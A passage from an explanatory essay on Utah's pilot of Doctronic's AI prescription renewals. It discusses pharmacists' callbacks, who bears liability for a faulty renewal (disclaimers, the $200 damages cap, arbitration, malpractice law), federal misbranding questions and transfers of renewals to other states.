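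But those totals are a poor measure of the harm callbacks would cause. People also miss doses because they forget, can't afford the drug or dislike its side effects, and faster renewals solve none of these problems. Gerke, Parikh and Cohen (2026), in a *New England Journal of Medicine* article excerpted in Guts and Growth's *AI Pilot Prescription Renewal in Utah*, ask whether the pilot targets a clinically meaningful problem.

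Some delay may even be useful. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) points out that doctors use the end of a prescription to bring patients in for a visit and check on other health issues. A renewal system that removed every delay would also remove some of those visits.

Pharmacists' time is the more immediate obstacle. They already have to contact clinics when patients ask for refills on prescriptions that have run out, as Doctronic noted in its proposal to Utah, and other prescriptions pile up in the meantime. If each call took five minutes, calling about all 2.64 billion of Surescripts' prescriptions from 2025 would take about 110,000 full-time workers, not counting the people who answered. Calling about one in 1,000 would take about 110. Workload is therefore a very strong argument against universal callbacks but a fairly weak one against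 selective callbacks, at least nationally. A single busy pharmacy might still struggle to fit them in.

Doctors complain that pharmacists already question too much. O'Reilly (2025), in *Investigating pharmacists’ refusal to fill valid physician orders*, describes a New Jersey pharmacist who refused to fill an eye doctor's prescription for a rosacea cream because it was "outside the prescriber's specialty". Rosacea is a skin condition that can increase the risk of inflamed eyelids, so the prescription made sense. Other doctors reported similar refusals for sedatives and anti-anxiety drugs.

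The American Medical Association (AMA), which published the article, represents doctors and had only individual complaints as evidence. In 2025 its delegates asked for a study of the problem. The AMA also wants pharmacies either to fill a valid prescription or to refer the patient to another pharmacy immediately and tell the doctor. That seems fair when everybody agrees that the prescription is valid, but a pharmacist who suspects a forgery doesn't yet know whether it is. Sending the patient elsewhere would only pass the problem to a pharmacist who knew less about it.

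Most of the complaints are about pharmacists questioning the treatment rather than where the request came from. Since 2023, AMA policy has treated "inappropriate inquiries" about a doctor's medical reasons as interference with medical practice. Calling only to ask "Did you send this?" takes less time and is much less likely to offend, but it misses a faulty AI renewal, because the answer is yes. To find out whether a drug is still appropriate, the pharmacist has to ask the kind of question doctors resent.

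Under a 2025 Illinois law, the prescriber decides how to treat chronic pain, and the pharmacist fills the prescription subject to the existing federal duty to judge whether it is legitimate. The law protects doctors from some second-guessing but doesn't specify what a pharmacist should do if no doctor made the decision.

### Doctronic's disclaimer and the $200 cap

Suppose Mark Jones stopped Smith's amlodipine because her blood pressure had fallen too low, but Doctronic renews it, and she faints and breaks her hip. If a doctor at a clinic had made this mistake, she would know where to complain. According to Nonalgorithmic, Jaiswal and colleagues describe the ordinary line of responsibility as a named clinician, a license, a board, and a malpractice insurer. For an automated renewal, they list five parties: the company that built the system, a physician it hired to check earlier requests,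 the state, the pharmacy, and the patient, who accepted the terms of service.

Doctronic is the obvious party to sue. Its agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy makes it "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the service and requires it to protect the Office and the licensing division from claims. The agreement also preserves injured people's legal remedies but doesn't create new ones, so Smith would still have to show that Doctronic owed her a duty of care and that the renewal caused her fall.

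Doctronic's terms of service made this harder. The company stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and that its services created no doctor–patient relationship. It also capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. At $4 a renewal, a patient who renewed one drug every month would pay $24 in six months, so the $200 cap would apply.

A $200 cap on Doctronic's liability would also remove most of the financial incentive that liability normally provides. At one bad request in 500, a check that prevents $80 of harm on average would save the company only 32 cents in damages. The company would still have other reasons to be careful, including its reputation and the state's power to end the pilot.

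In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy called for Doctronic to remove the malpractice disclaimer without replacing it, stop denying a doctor–patient relationship for AI renewals, and stop applying the cap to claims about those renewals. The Office reasoned that Doctronic was in practice exercising the kind of clinical judgment that exposes doctors to malpractice claims. A court might have refused to enforce the disclaimer anyway, but a patient who read it could have decided not to sue.

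It is unclear whether Doctronic made all three changes. Undated slides from the State of Utah list "Terms and conditions updates to clarify liability" among the pilot's improvements. But Jaiswal and colleagues, whose article appeared on August 31, still described terms that denied the relationship and capped damages. They may have read an earlier version of the terms.

A version of Doctronic's *Terms of Service* that mentions a separate "Utah Renewal Service" sends disputes to arbitration instead of court, with some exceptions and without overriding rights that patients can't give up. Smith could receive compensation through arbitration, but it normally produces no public precedent. If most injured patients had to use it, courts might have few chances to decide who is responsible for an AI renewal.

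Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said it was unclear whether the company behind an AI system would bear the responsibility that a signing doctor normally has. Courts had not settled the question, she said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), "mostly because they have not been asked to yet". Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind AI malpractice insurance policy. That makes money more likely to be available for Smith, but the published accounts don't give the policy's limits or exclusions.

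Even the type of lawsuit Smith could bring is uncertain. Utah's malpractice statute covers listed health professionals and "others rendering similar care and services". If that includes an AI company, Smith would have to follow the special rules for malpractice claims. Otherwise, she might sue for ordinary negligence or for a defective product. The American College of Physicians told Utah's medical board that developers must be accountable for their models' performance, but its position doesn't bind a court.

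### The named prescriber, the network and the pharmacy

Utah promised not to discipline Doctronic's physicians for allowing renewals to be issued in their names, but Smith could still sue the physician named on hers. Doctronic's terms describe the service as "physician-authorized", while its *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* (2026) says a physician doesn't need to approve each renewal. The phrase "physician-authorized" supports the view that a licensed professional vouches for the prescription, but it also helps Smith argue that the named physician authorized hers. The physician could reply that he approved only a set of rules and had never heard of her.

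If Smith won, she might be able to collect only from the physician's insurer. The Utah Legislature's *Medical Malpractice Modifications* (2025), a bill also known as HB 503, would restrict collecting malpractice judgments from health care providers personally. White Coat Investor, a finance site for doctors, treats the bill as law and expects doctors to have less reason to settle. It also reports an objection from patients' lawyers, who say the change effectively caps damages at $1 million.

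Jaiswal and colleagues' list leaves out the e-prescribing network. If a network's software changed "one tablet daily" to "one tablet twice daily", the network would have made the error itself, and the basis for a claim against it would be fairly clear. Whether a network should be liable for failing to notice 1,000 similar faulty renewals is a harder question. It is better placed to spot them than any single pharmacy, but no statute or ruling from 2025 or 2026 appears to require it to look. Contracts among the network, software vendors and pharmacies may divide the losses, but they don't normally bind a patient who never signed them.

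The pharmacy's liability depends partly on what the pharmacist knew. Quarles asks how the pharmacist's federal duty to judge a prescription's legitimacy applies when AI decides the renewal. That duty doesn't cover amlodipine, so Smith would have to rely on Utah pharmacy law and ordinary negligence.

A clear AI label could weaken the pharmacy's legal position. If the pharmacist saw the label and dispensed the drug without asking questions, Smith's lawyer could argue that the label should have prompted some. But the pharmacist couldn't learn from the label why Jones had stopped the drug. It would be fairer to pharmacists to include a list of the records the AI system had used, so they could see what was missing.

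### Does Utah's waiver make the prescription valid?

Federal law treats a prescription drug as misbranded if a pharmacy dispenses it without a prescription from a practitioner "licensed by law" to administer it. Gerke, Parikh and Cohen raise the possibility that AI prescribing violates this rule, according to Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot*. Because the violation is dispensing the drug, the pharmacy could bear the legal risk, though it may know the least about how the prescribing decision was made.

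Gerke told the Illinois News Bureau that a state waiver doesn't automatically make unproven medical technology lawful at the federal level. Public Citizen, a consumer group, implied that Utah's waiver was enough when it wrote that the drugs would have been misbranded without it.

Gerke seems to have the better argument. Utah agreed not to enforce certain state rules, but it didn't license the AI system, and the agreement leaves Doctronic subject to every federal law. Doctronic's best reply is probably that a licensed physician is named on each prescription and approved the rules behind it. No court appears to have decided whether that is enough.

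The Food and Drug Administration declined to comment on the dispute and said the issue was outside its purview, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. A federal case against a Utah pharmacy therefore looks unlikely for now. But the agency's silence doesn't make the prescriptions valid, and its position could change.

Congress could settle part of the question by passing the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, Representative David Schweikert's bill to let AI systems prescribe approved drugs if state law also authorizes them to. The bill does not appear to have become law. Quarles also sees a conflict between Utah's pilot and a December 2025 executive order against state rules that obstruct a uniform national AI policy. But Utah's waiver loosens rules for AI, so it is a less obvious target than a state law that restricts AI.

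### Dispensing in another state

Doctronic currently requires both the patient and the pharmacy to be in Utah. This avoids most cross-state problems, but Smith might move to Idaho and ask a pharmacy there to take over her prescription. Quarles asks whether a pharmacy may transfer an AI renewal across state lines, and whether the receiving state would consider it valid, invalid or ambiguous. Most state laws are written for prescriptions issued by licensed humans, and Utah's promise not to enforce its own rules doesn't bind Idaho's regulators.

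Idaho might treat the named physician as the prescriber and accept the renewal like any other out-of-state prescription. It might instead conclude that an AI system made the decision and that Idaho law doesn't recognize an AI system as a prescriber. The Idaho pharmacist may not know that the question arises. Doctronic tells patients that its prescription is "a standard electronic prescription, the same as one written by any licensed provider", and an AI label could easily be lost in a transfer.

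Some states have begun to restrict the titles AI may use. Since January 1, 2026, Oregon has barred any "nonhuman entity" from using a nursing title. The Oregon law doesn't resolve the pharmacist's question, because a Doctronic renewal carries a physician's name and the AI system doesn't use a nursing title. Doctronic was in talks to expand to Arizona and Wyoming in June 2026, according to Marketplace.

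Until a state answers these questions, a pharmacist who knows that a transferred renewal came from an AI system could call Jones's clinic and ask for a new prescription. If Jones agreed, the pharmacy would no longer need to rely on Utah's waiver. If he had stopped the drug, the pharmacist would learn that from the call.
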